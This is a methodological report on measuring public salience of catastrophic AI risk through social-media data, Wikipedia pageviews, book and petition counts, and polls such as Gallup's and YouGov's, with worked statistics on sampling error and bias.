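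Reddit's own API is a poor substitute when measuring past discussion. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, used a common tool that returns at most 1,000 posts per query. In a community with 200 new posts a day, the latest 1,000 go back only five days. An analyst therefore has to start collecting before a wave of discussion begins, which is hard to do.

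Google's search results can't replace the missing platform data either. *Navigating the Post-API Dilemma* compared them with data from Reddit and Twitter and found that they gave a biased picture. Meta closed CrowdTangle, the main tool for studying public posts on Facebook and Instagram, on August 14, 2024.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to get some of these data. Article 40(12) requires very large platforms, which at least about 10% of the EU's population use each month, to give qualified researchers access to public data. Article 40(4) lets researchers who pass a stricter check request private data.

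Researchers outside Europe can also apply, but they need a nonprofit affiliation and a project that concerns systemic risks to the EU. A study of whether Americans are talking more about extinction from AI might not qualify, and a journalist or a commercial pollster probably wouldn't.

Researchers' early experience of applying for data was poor. Mimizuka and colleagues received 180 responses to a survey of researchers and interviewed 19 people between October 2024 and February 2025. Most of those who had applied had either heard nothing or been rejected. When asked why they hadn't applied to X, 15 respondents called the application process problematic, and only one said they had no interest in the data. The respondents were volunteers from professional groups, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

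The EU fined X €120 million in late 2025, partly for its treatment of researchers. In July 2026, the EU accepted X's proposed remedies (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). They cover researchers' access to data (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to carry them out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026), so the deadline is in January 2027. Musk is also trying to overturn the fine, with the US government's support (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

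Reddit may become easier to study around December 2026. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the European Commission added Reddit to its list of very large platforms in August 2026. The extra duties for these platforms start four months after they receive notice. The duties won't bring back posts that users delete before then.

### What the lost data break

Free access to Twitter data ended at about the time of the spring 2023 wave of attention to AI risk. Many Twitter series therefore stop just before the events analysts would most like to compare with those of 2026, and a series started in 2026 has no baseline.

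Old samples are also hard to collect again. Twitter's rules generally allowed researchers to share the ID numbers of posts but not large collections of their text, so anyone checking a study had to download the posts again. Downloading was once free. Now that it isn't, nobody can cheaply repeat an old search with better terms. A sample collected in 2019 by searching for "artificial intelligence" can't be used to count the people who wrote about "superintelligence" without using the words "artificial intelligence".

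Deleted posts create a false upward trend, because older posts have had more time to disappear. Suppose that users write the same number of posts about AI extinction every month and that 10% of surviving posts vanish each year. An analyst who downloads everything in late 2026 will find nearly all of that autumn's posts but only 0.9³ = 73% of those from autumn 2023, so constant discussion will look like growth of 37%. Pushshift saved Reddit posts as they appeared, including many that users later deleted. Using its data for earlier years and a recent download for later ones would bias the trend downward, because the later data would be missing more posts.

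### What studies of X and Reddit found

Many studies examine how people discuss AI on these platforms, but few give the share of discussion that concerns catastrophe. One exception, *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), collected 300 tweets containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence" over three weeks in April and May 2019. Only 172 were about artificial intelligence, and some of the others were about the basketball player Allen Iverson. Eight of the 172 (5%) concerned existential risk, compared with six about economic inequality and seven about oppression and discrimination. With so few tweets, the true share for existential risk could have been anywhere from 2% to 9%.

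Other studies from before 2025 are useful mainly as history. *Mapping AI Ethics Narratives* (2024) covers Twitter from 2015 to 2022, so it ends just before the 2023 wave. *Tweeting AI* (2017) compared posts by AI experts with those by other users. It is easy to misquote because it also mentions that discussion of AI had risen sharply since 2009 and that fears of losing control were growing. Those findings describe newspaper articles, not tweets, and match Fast and Horvitz's study of the *New York Times* almost word for word.

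Many studies measure sentiment, usually with software that scores each post as positive, negative or neutral. Sentiment is a poor measure of concern about catastrophe, because a calm argument that AI will kill everyone may score as neutral while a furious complaint about a chatbot outage scores as negative. *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024) examined discussion of the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI training. The conversation visibly changed but the sentiment scores didn't reflect it, so the study added keyword coding.

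Negative posts about AI can express doubt about its abilities rather than fear of it. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023) found more negative than positive comments in several Reddit communities, including r/technology and r/Futurology. Some of the criticism came from people who doubted that systems such as GPT-4 were intelligent at all.

Recent work has the same limitation. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tracked Reddit posts about chatbots weekly from late 2022 to late 2025. The share of posts about OpenAI that were negative rose from 27% to 46%. This doesn't necessarily show growing alarm about AI risk, because the study was about reactions to new models, and users who dislike an update may have no view on extinction.

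The way researchers choose posts also limits what they can conclude. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) searched six Reddit communities for the phrase "AI slop" between January 2023 and October 2025. The researchers chose two of the communities because people there already discussed slop and its effects. This suits a study of how people talk about slop, but a rising count in these communities could just mean that they had gained members.

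*Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) found that keyword searches did not produce a usable sample of posts about AI and layoffs, but choosing a set of accounts did. The same approach would give a clean series of posts about catastrophic risk, but it would miss newcomers, and claims about public attention are largely about them. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Coxon had never posted on X before announcing the resignation there, so a list of established accounts would have missed the announcement.

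Two Reddit studies offer a better model for testing whether an event changed a discussion. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) trained a classifier to find the relevant posts, then used regression to look for shifts around major AI events. *Large Language Lovers* did something similar for the release of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, with a method called interrupted time series analysis. In its simplest form, the equation is

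*y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *d*(*t* − *T*)*D* + error

Here *y*(*t*) could be the share of active authors who discuss catastrophic risk in week *t*, and *T* is the week of the event. *D* is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The terms *a* and *b* describe the earlier level and trend, *c* is the immediate jump, and *d* is the change in the weekly trend. A brief surge would give a positive *c* and a negative *d*. The method can't separate the effect of Coxon's post from that of anything else that happened in the same week, and an analyst who picks the date after seeing a jump in the data will nearly always estimate a jump there.

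No study since 2025 appears to have measured how much X or Reddit users as a whole discuss catastrophic AI risk.

### Bluesky, YouTube and TikTok

Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, is the most open of the newer sources. It broadcasts all public posts in a free live feed and gives each account a permanent identifier, so distinct authors are easy to count, but it has no public view counts. Bluesky required invitations until February 2024, so it offers no useful baseline for the 2023 wave. Many of its users joined because they disliked what X had become, so their posts can show whether Bluesky's users reacted to an event but are a poor guide to the wider public.

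YouTube's free API gives current view, like and comment counts for individual videos. An analyst who wants to know when people watched a video has to record these counts repeatedly, as with posts on X. In March 2025, YouTube began counting a view each time a short video starts to play or replays, so any series that crosses that date should leave short videos out.

TikTok requires researchers to apply for access, and the connection can fail even after approval. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) compared how five kinds of source, including news, Reddit and TikTok, described the use of language models in health. Its TikTok data stop in August 2024 because of an unresolved API error. After that month, any combined trend excludes TikTok, which had mentioned some risks less often than the other sources.

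### LessWrong and the EA Forum

Posts on two specialist sites, LessWrong and the EA Forum, are much easier to count than posts on any of these platforms. LessWrong serves the rationalist community, whose members try to reason more accurately and have long worried about AI. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as one of many hubs in a wider network that discusses rapidly advancing AI. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Both sites show each post's date, author and votes, and LessWrong's archive goes back to 2009, well before the wave of 2014–15. Authors often publish the same essay on both sites, so a combined count should include it only once.

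These sites are good sources for what specialists are discussing and which terms they use, so they can help an analyst build a search list. The term p(doom), for example, was specialist slang long before newspapers printed it. The sites are misleading as evidence about the public, because most of their regular users were thinking about catastrophic risk before the wider public heard of it. The number of posts can also rise for internal reasons, such as a writing contest or a new research program whose members publish their work there.

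Specialists may hardly react to an event that surprises everyone else. Newton, a journalist who has covered AI safety for years, wrote that Coxon's post made little impression at first, partly because other Anthropic employees had already resigned over safety. If regular LessWrong users reacted the same way, the number of posts they wrote could have stayed almost flat in the week Coxon's post passed 150 million views.

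Large platforms also contain specialist communities. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* included both r/technology and r/slatestarcodex, which formed around a rationalist blog. An analyst should report such communities separately, since a few of them could produce most of the posts about extinction in a Reddit sample.

### Bots and ranking changes

Language models can now write convincing posts about human extinction in any quantity. The clearest examples come from social networks where all the accounts are AI agents. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) analyzed one with 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments, nearly half of which had little substance. Of about 210 posts it classified as fearful, 41 expressed existential anxiety and seven were apocalyptic. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) includes a category for talk of human extinction, enslavement or purges. On another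 network, *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found the hashtag #KillAllHumans, which referred to a fictional celebration of human extinction.

A keyword search would count all of these as discussion of catastrophic risk. Leaving out AI-only networks is easy, but similar programs can post on X and Reddit, and outsiders don't know how many do. Counting distinct authors instead of posts does little to fix this, because one operator can run thousands of accounts. It helps to check for signs such as near-identical wording or accounts that post around the clock, but filters can also remove real people. A rule that dropped every account without a posting history would have excluded Coxon's post, so it is safer to report the trend both with and without suspicious accounts.

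Changes in how platforms rank posts mostly affect view counts. On X, a new recommendation formula can multiply the audience for a subject even if what users want to read hasn't changed. Luck also matters. Lichtenberg points out that a post can take off because of the algorithm's timing or which accounts shared it first, while a nearly identical earlier post fails. Coxon had no following from earlier posts, so the resignation post must have depended heavily on sharing and recommendations.

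An analyst can test for a ranking change by tracking posts on unrelated subjects from accounts of similar size. If typical views double in the same week for both these posts and posts about AI risk, the platform is the likely cause. Post and author counts depend less directly on ranking, but people write about what they see, so if X showed posts about AI to more users, more of them would eventually write about it.

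## Wikipedia pageviews and other records of interest

Anyone can look up how many times people opened a Wikipedia article on any day since July 1, 2015, without paying or applying for access. The figures are easier to work with than those from Google Trends because they are counts. An article that had 2,000 views on a day in 2016 still has 2,000 for that day after a new record in 2026, whereas Google Trends would rescale the old value toward zero. Analysts can also add up the counts of several articles.

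### How Wikimedia counts a view

In *Page views*, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, defines a view as a successful request for a page from a browser or from Wikipedia's mobile app, not counting edits. Someone who opens an article twice in a day adds two views.

The foundation changed how it counts pageviews in 2015. *The great decline in Wikipedia pageviews (full version)* explains that the older counts for individual articles, which go back to December 2007, left out mobile visits and included bots. The older counts are still useful for comparing one month of 2014 with another. Joining them to the current series would create a false jump in mid-2015, when mobile readers enter the count, or a false drop for an article that bots visited heavily.

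The current series sorts views into three groups. "Spider" views come from programs that identify themselves, such as search engines' crawlers. "Automated" views come from programs that don't identify themselves but that Wikimedia's rules detect. Everything else counts as a "user" view, so that group includes views from people and from any bots that escaped detection.

Wikimedia introduced the "automated" group on April 29, 2020, according to *Update regular reporting to reflect break-out of "automated" traffic*, an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker. Until then, those bots counted as users. Engineers writing on Phabricator before the change put the true bot share of requests as much as 5 to 8 points above the reported 20%. If the new rules caught all of these bots, the "user" count would have fallen by 6 to 10% even with no change in readership. The drop could be much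 larger for a single article. The engineers gave "Line shaft", an article about a part of old factory machinery, as an example of a bot spike.

To make earlier pageviews comparable with those after April 2020, an analyst can calculate the ratio of "user" views to combined "user" and "automated" views in the months after that date, then multiply the earlier counts by it. Using the combined figure throughout would be simpler, but bot traffic has grown too large. Petrillo and Müller's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* puts bots at 35% of pageviews.

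The software still counts some bots as human. In one case on Wikimedia Phabricator, requests came from what looked like ordinary Chrome browsers in the Netherlands, Belgium and Singapore, and most were counted as human. In 2025, the foundation noticed unusually heavy "human" traffic from Brazil, tightened its rules for detecting bots and reclassified its data for March to August. Much of the apparent rise in May and June had come from bots. *Wikipedia at 25*, a Pew Research Center analysis (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026), reports that human views after the revision were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024.

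Past counts can therefore change, though not because of a new peak. Analysts should record the download date and download the whole series again for each update, instead of adding new months to an old file. The revised months overlap with the unexplained jump in Google searches for "AI risk" in summer 2025, so a rise in Wikipedia views in an old download wouldn't confirm that the jump was real.

The share of views from phones gives a quick test for false traffic. Seets and colleagues discarded pages with less than 5% or more than 95% mobile views. Their monthly list of the most-viewed English articles shows why such tests matter. AMGTV, a small American television network, came first in September and October 2016, with 8.4 million and 9.6 million views, which public interest in the network seems unlikely to explain.

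### Building a usable series

1. **Choose the articles before looking at their numbers.** Each should have existed for the whole period, since an article has no views before someone creates it.
2. **Collect every title.** Wikimedia doesn't add views of a redirect (an alternative title that forwards readers) to the article's own count. The same goes for former titles. "Existential risk from artificial intelligence" was for years "Existential risk from artificial general intelligence", and an analyst who downloads only the current title will see readership appear almost from nowhere.
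3. **Select "user" traffic,** with the adjustment for April 2020 if the series crosses that date, and check the mobile share around any spike.
4. **Add up the languages.** English accounts for only 49% of Wikipedia views since 2015, according to Seets and colleagues. Keep to languages that had the article from the start, because otherwise each new translation adds views. Leave the other languages out if the question is about Americans, though English articles have readers all over the world too.
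5. **Divide by total views** of the same language editions, using the same type of traffic.
6. **Compare whole weeks.** Views tend to dip at weekends, as Wikimedia notes in the guide to its pageviews tool.

### Which articles to count

No article attracts only people who are curious about catastrophe:

| Article | Other readers it attracts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk from artificial intelligence | Students writing essays; people following links from other AI articles | Few newcomers know the phrase |
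| AI alignment | Machine-learning students and job seekers | Technical, so a frightening news story may not lead people to it |
| Superintelligence | Readers of company news and science fiction | Attracts some people who want Nick Bostrom's book, which has its own article |
| Biographies of people who warn about AI | Anyone who sees the name in the news | Deaths, prizes and scandals cause the largest peaks |

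The first article in the table is the best single choice, because a reader has little reason to open it except an interest in the subject. Pageviews of biographies probably rise fastest after news, since a story gives readers a name to look up, but they can be badly misleading. Stephen Hawking was among the best-known people to warn about AI in 2014, but his article drew 12.2 million views in March 2018 because he had died. Geoffrey Hinton's article would have attracted many readers in October 2024, when he won a Nobel Prize in physics. Someone unknown until a news event, such as Jacob Coxon, usually has no article beforehand and so no baseline.

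It's better to keep biographies in a separate series. If views of a biography and of the risk article both rise in the same week, some readers probably went on from the person to read about the risk. If only views of the biography rise, readers may have wanted only to know who the person was.

### Published figures

Nobody appears to have published a time series of pageviews for Wikipedia's articles on catastrophic AI risk, although downloading the data takes a few minutes. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* has tables and charts of data from Google Scholar, Google Trends and Google Books, but no pageviews.

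The available figures concern AI in general. Deseret News (2023) reported that the English Wikipedia article on ChatGPT was the most viewed of 2023, with nearly 50 million views, and that it had over 78 million across all languages. English Wikipedia had more than 84 billion views that year (Grantham-Philips, 2023), so the article received about one in every 1,700. In the first half of the year, it received between 100,000 and 400,000 views nearly every day. The open letter calling for a pause in AI training and the statement on extinction were both published in that period, but people had plenty of other reasons to look up ChatGPT, and some may have been trying to reach the chatbot itself.

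Poleg's *AI Ate the Future* tracks the article "Artificial intelligence" as a share of views of 20 Wikipedia articles on future-related topics. The share rose from 28.4% in 2019 to 41.0% in 2025, so the ratio of AI views to views of the other 19 articles grew by about 75%. Growing interest in AI could have caused that, but so could a 43% fall in views of the others. Poleg warns that the choice of the 20 topics is editorial, and that article names and links within Wikipedia affect the result. The series does not measure attention to AI risk.

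### How closely views follow the news

Large news events send people to Wikipedia. The article on the activist Charlie Kirk received nearly 15 million views on September 10, 2025, the day a gunman killed him, compared with 5.2 million in its entire previous history. The basketball player Kobe Bryant's article received 9.5 million on the day he died, according to *Article traffic jumps*, a list that Wikipedia editors maintain.

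These examples can't show how often news coverage leads to pageviews, because they leave out every story that didn't produce a jump. The largest peaks also tend to come from certain kinds of news. Seets and colleagues found that 46% of the articles that topped English Wikipedia's monthly pageviews since 2015 were about prominent people and 31% were about films or television shows. A warning from a group of scientists is a different kind of story, and its readers may feel that the news report has told them enough, so flat pageviews for "AI alignment" in a week of heavy coverage wouldn't show that the public ignored the news.

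To test how reliably views of the articles on AI risk rise after news events, an analyst could choose about 20 events by how much news coverage they received, without looking at the views, and check how often views rose in the following week. Wikimedia doesn't publish where each article's readers came from, so even a close match in timing can't show that they came from the news.

### Fewer people are visiting Wikipedia

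Pageviews from 2023 and 2026 are also hard to compare because people increasingly get Wikipedia's information without opening Wikipedia. Monthly visits fell by over 1.1 billion, or 23%, between 2022 and 2025, according to figures from the analytics company Similarweb in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper. The article's author doubts that AI summaries are the main cause and suspects a generational change in habits.

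*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) is the best-known attempt to isolate the effect of AI summaries on Wikipedia pageviews. Google began showing AI Overviews, its written answers above the search results, in the United States in March 2024, months before it did so in India, Indonesia, Japan and Brazil. The researchers compared views of 52,262 English Wikipedia articles with views of the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. In the April 2026 version, they estimated that AI Overviews cut views of the English articles by about 15%.

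The 15% figure is probably too high. It comes from the difference between two absolute drops in average daily views, which fell by 242 for the English articles (from 1,458 to 1,216) and by only about 21 for the others. But the English articles had almost ten times as many views to begin with. In percentage terms, English views fell by 16.6% and views in the other languages by 13.5%, which leaves a gap of less than 4% that could be due to AI Overviews. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that a later estimate from the University of Washington research puts the loss at about 5% of visits from search engines, and that Google disputes the measure.

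The Indian School of Business paper *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* describes a field experiment in which clicks on ordinary search results fell by 39.8% where an AI Overview appeared. The two results are compatible. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite audits in which the overviews appeared on about 18% of searches, and 39.8% of 18% is roughly 7%.

As with searches that move to chatbots, the decline distorts an article's share of views if some subjects lose readers faster than others. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found the largest relative losses for articles on culture and much smaller ones for science and technology. Suppose total views fall by 23% while views of an article on AI risk fall by 10%, with public interest in the subject unchanged. The article's share then rises by 17% (0.90 / 0.77 = 1.17), which looks like growing attention. If people interested in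 AI moved to chatbots faster than other readers, the share would fall instead.

Pageviews for a fixed group of science and technology articles unrelated to AI would be a better denominator than pageviews for the whole site. In *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, Villa (2026) looks at 5,000 articles in eight languages to see which topics are losing views. The same approach could show how far traffic to AI articles diverges from traffic to other science and technology articles.

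When a chatbot fetches a Wikipedia page to answer someone's question, the request reflects that person's interest in the subject but shouldn't count as a human view. A proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator would let analysts identify these requests for the most important AI agents, so some of the missing demand may become visible again. Until such data are public, small differences in pageviews between 2023 and 2026 mean as little as they do in Google Trends.

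### Books, petitions, videos and speeches

**Book sales** reflect more effort than clicks, since buyers spend money and perhaps hours reading. They overrepresent people who were already interested, and supporters can influence them. When Nate Soares announced *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in May 2025, four months before its release, he asked people to pre-order so that the publisher would print and promote more copies, according to Timelines Wiki. Bestseller lists generally count pre-orders in the first week of sale, so months of purchases by existing supporters can look like sudden public interest. A book can also climb the rankings because its competitors sold less. Copies sold per week, excluding the first week and any bulk orders, would be a better indicator.

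**Petition signatures** require agreement as well as attention, so people who read a petition and reject it aren't counted. The total also depends on how many supporters the organizers can email. Signature counts are running totals, like view counts on X, so new signatures per day are more useful. Comparing different petitions is risky, because a call for a six-month pause and a call for a permanent ban appeal to different people. The UK Parliament's petition site is one of the better sources, because it accepts only British citizens and UK residents and publishes signatures by constituency. But petitions there qualify for a government response at 10,000 signatures and for consideration for a debate at 100,000, so campaigners have a reason to push hardest just below those numbers.

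**Podcast and video views** depend heavily on who made the program. If a channel with ten million subscribers releases a film about AI extinction, the film's views mostly reflect the channel's popularity. A fairer measure divides the film's views by the number the channel's other videos typically had at the same age. A film with 3 million views after a week, on a channel where 1 million is typical, got three times the usual number. Podcast downloads are even less reliable, because apps automatically download episodes for subscribers who never play them.

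Britain's Hansard and the US Congressional Record document **words spoken in legislatures**. Both are free, searchable and dated, and go back far beyond 2014. They measure the attention of politicians, who may be responding to voters, lobbyists or one another. As with posts, it helps to count distinct speakers as well as mentions. It also helps to divide mentions by sitting days, because legislatures sit more in some months than in others. For example, if members mention AI extinction four times over two sitting days in August and 20 times over 15 sitting days in September, the raw count rises fivefold, but mentions per sitting day fall from 2 to about 1.3.

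## Survey questions that measure salience

Surveys can ask people directly what is on their minds, which search and pageview counts cannot do, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Three polls of Americans in August and September 2026 differed in how much they prompted respondents. Gallup asked for the country's most important problem without suggesting a subject, and 1% named technology. The Existential Risk Observatory asked about human extinction, and 34% listed AI among three possible causes. The third poll asked about the risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% said it was at least moderate.

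### The most important problem

Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets people answer in their own words. Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), which reports its July survey, describes the method. Interviewers phoned a random sample of 1,200 adults, at least 80% of them on cell phones. Gallup then weighted the results to match the population on age, education, party identification and other traits.

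People can name more than one problem. In September the answers added up to 133%, or about 1.3 per person. Gallup sorts them into categories, and the one closest to AI is "Advancement of computers/technology". These are Gallup's figures for that category in 2026:

| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| <0.5% | <0.5% | <0.5% | 1% | <0.5% | <0.5% | <0.5% | 1% | 1% |

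With 1,200 respondents, a rounded 1% is between 6 and 18 people, and less than 0.5% is fewer than six. Gallup's four-point margin of error applies to shares near 50%. The margin is smaller for a share near 1%, but still large compared with the share. If 1% of the sample names technology, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.2%. This range allows for weighting, which makes Gallup's 1,200 interviews about as informative as a simple random sample of 600. The difference between July and August is therefore not evidence of a real change. Even a true doubling from 1% to 2% would usually be too small to distinguish from chance.

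A large jump would be visible, though, because answers to this question can change quickly. The share naming war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% in February to 5% in March and 8% in April, after the war with Iran began. Immigration doubled from 10% to 20% between January and February, then fell to 14%. Gallup began its September interviews before Jacob Coxon's resignation post, so that month's 1% doesn't show whether the post had an effect. But if the post led even 5% of Americans to name AI, a survey conducted entirely after it should show the jump, provided that Gallup counts those answers in the technology category.

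That is not certain, because someone who fears losing a job to AI may be counted under "Unemployment/Jobs", and someone angry that a data center has raised electricity bills may be counted under the cost of living. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. Any undercount from jobs answers is small, however, because only 1% of Gallup's respondents named unemployment or jobs in September, and the highest figure between January and September was 3%. Even if every jobs answer in September had been about AI, the combined share would have been only about 2%. Another 5% gave answers that Gallup put under "Other non-economic", and some of those could also concern AI.

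The technology category can also include answers that have nothing to do with AI, such as complaints about smartphones or social media. Only the original answers could show how many people had AI in mind, and how many of those were thinking of human extinction.

Forecasters expect the number to rise. The combined estimate of 96 people on the forecasting site Metaculus is that 11.7% of Americans will name AI or technology in January 2028 (*What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*). That would be slightly above immigration's share in September 2026.

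### Three causes of human extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory asks people to name three possible causes of extinction, starting with the most likely. AI therefore competes with nuclear war and asteroids for a mention, but not with inflation, which is why far more people mention it than in Gallup's poll. The group's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) gives the full series. For each survey, the group recruited about 300 participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies.

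Some of the differences between surveys could be sampling error, which arises because a survey questions only some of the population. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

and the usual margin of error is 1.96 times that. At 34% with 300 people, the margin is 5.4 points. To compare two surveys of the same size, an analyst divides the change by its own standard error:

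*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) / *n*)

where *p̄* is the average of the two shares. If nothing had changed, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time.

| Period | Share naming AI | *z* | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to April 2023 | 7% to 12% | 2.1 | 4% |
| April 2023 to April 2024 | 12% to 15% | 1.1 | 28% |
| April 2024 to December 2025 | 15% to 24% | 2.8 | 0.5% |
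| December 2025 to August 2026 | 24% to 34% | 2.7 | 0.7% |

The rise from 12% to 15% is well within sampling error, so the series can't show whether awareness grew in the year after April 2023. The increase from 7% to 12% is borderline, and rounding alone could put its z-statistic on either side of the 1.96 threshold. The last two increases are too large for sampling error to explain, but their size is uncertain. The true rise between December 2025 and August 2026 could have been from about 3 to 17 points.

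The Observatory also claims in its headline that "the curve is steepening", though it describes this as somewhat speculative in the text. Awareness rose by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, then by 1.25 points a month until August. Both rates depend on the December survey, so if that reading was a few points too low, the earlier rise would look slower than it was and the later one faster. The difference between the two rates has a *z* of only about 1.4, so the data support a rise in awareness much better than they support an accelerating one.

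### What sampling error leaves out

These calculations treat the participants as a random sample of American adults, which they aren't. Prolific's participants volunteered, they are comfortable online, and many have probably taken other studies about AI. They may well have heard more about AI risk than most people. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If Prolific has too many heavy users of AI, 34% is probably an overestimate, and a larger sample from Prolific wouldn't correct that.

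A trend can still be accurate despite this kind of bias if the bias stays the same. The Observatory has kept its question, recruitment site and sample size constant, which helps. But Prolific's pool of participants and the way they answer may have changed between 2022 and 2026. The most worrying possibility is that some now paste the question into a chatbot, which would be very likely to include AI in a list of extinction risks. If nobody did this in December 2025, but 13% did in August 2026 and all of their answers listed AI, the measured share would rise from 24% to 34% without any change in what people knew. There's no evidence of cheating on that scale, but an analyst should be able to check for it by looking for answers with suspiciously similar, polished wording. The Observatory invites people who want its data to get in touch.

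The limit of three answers causes a different problem, because people who know the claims about AI may leave it out if they consider other causes more likely. A reader raised this objection when the Existential Risk Observatory published its 24% result. The group replied that the limit probably has little effect, because hardly anyone has three other serious extinction worries. That is debatable, given the results of YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which 1,128 Americans could pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. Nuclear war was chosen by 55%, climate change by 34% and a pandemic by 26%. A list makes causes easier to think of, but none of these is obscure, and together they could push AI out of someone's top three. Conversely, as memories of COVID-19 fade, AI could replace pandemics in people's answers even if they have learned nothing new about it.

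The list also doesn't show how likely people think these risks are. One participant may list AI third and put the odds at one in a million, while another may list it first and put them at one in two. The Observatory has also asked for probabilities, but found that many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as an existential risk. It therefore prefers the open question, and reports that the two methods usually showed similar trends.

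### Questions that name AI

The 63% comes from a poll that the London firm Public First conducted for Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), the poll questioned 2,064 US adults online from September 13 to 15, within a week of Coxon's post. Of these, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk, 26% saw a moderate one, and 22% saw a very small risk or none.

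A writer could summarize these answers in three ways: 17% expect the worst, 37% see at least a significant risk, or 63% see at least a moderate one. Landymore (2026) used the 63% figure for the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But the question was about the size of a risk, not about fear, and someone who calls a risk moderate is not necessarily terrified. The word "now" is also unsupported, because a single poll can't show a change.

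The published margin of error, 2.2 points, matches the formula above for a simple random sample of 2,064. Unlike Gallup's, it apparently doesn't account for weighting, and it can't account for differences between people who take online polls and everyone else. A few extra points of error wouldn't change the main result, since 63% chose one side, but they would make it harder to tell whether a drop to 60% in a repeat poll was a real change.

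YouGov's question is better for tracking change because it has used the same wording since 2023. It asks people "how concerned, if at all," they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) first asked it in April of that year and YouGov repeated it in November. The late-2024 figure appears in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

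| Date | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November 27 to December 3, 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

The three-point drop during 2023 could be noise once weighting is taken into account, but the seven-point drop over the following year is too large to be noise. The 2024 survey also asked about several other aspects of AI, which may have affected the answers. According to YouGov, concern grew again between March and June 2025. By September 2026 it had reached 61% among liberals.

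Prompted concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, while the Observatory's figures for unprompted awareness show no sign of a fall. These findings are compatible, because a person may worry less about AI than in the months after ChatGPT's release, yet think of it more readily when somebody mentions extinction.

Small changes in a question's wording can affect answers as much as a year of news. In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology", rather than AI, ending the human race, and 37% of Republicans were concerned. Six months later, 44% of conservatives were concerned when asked about AI. Because AI is a technology, at least as many people should worry about the broader threat. Events in between and the difference between Republicans and conservatives may explain some of the gap, but people also tend to find a specific, vivid threat more worrying than the general category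 that contains it.

The answers a poll offers can also affect its results. Politico's respondents could say either that AI was "good enough" and development should pause (48%) or that development should continue (31%). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The Politico poll had no obvious answer for people with that view, so some of the 48% may have wanted to slow development rather than pause it.

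### Why so many people agree and so few bring it up

Suppose every American considers AI the country's third most important problem. All of them would call it important in a prompted poll, but hardly any would mention it in Gallup's, because most people stop after one or two answers. A near-zero result in Gallup's poll means that few people put AI at the very top, but many could still be worried about it.

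Gallup's wording widens the gap by asking about the problem facing the country "today". Someone who is almost certain that AI will destroy humanity in 2060 can reasonably answer "the cost of living". Others may name a different problem because they doubt that the government can do anything about AI. Lakshya Jain, director of political data at The Argument, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs suggested that the danger remains theoretical to voters until it affects their own lives. Jain compared it with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans once it happened. If Jain and Yank-Jacobs are right, salience could stay low for years and then jump in a crisis.

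Another explanation is that some people who agree with a prompted question had no opinion until they heard it. The April 2023 YouGov survey asked how likely nine possible threats were to wipe out humanity. Of those surveyed, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to do so, and 25% said the same of an alien invasion. It is hard to believe that a quarter of Americans feared an alien invasion. Many were probably being open-minded or not taking the question very seriously, and some people must have answered the question about AI for the same reasons.

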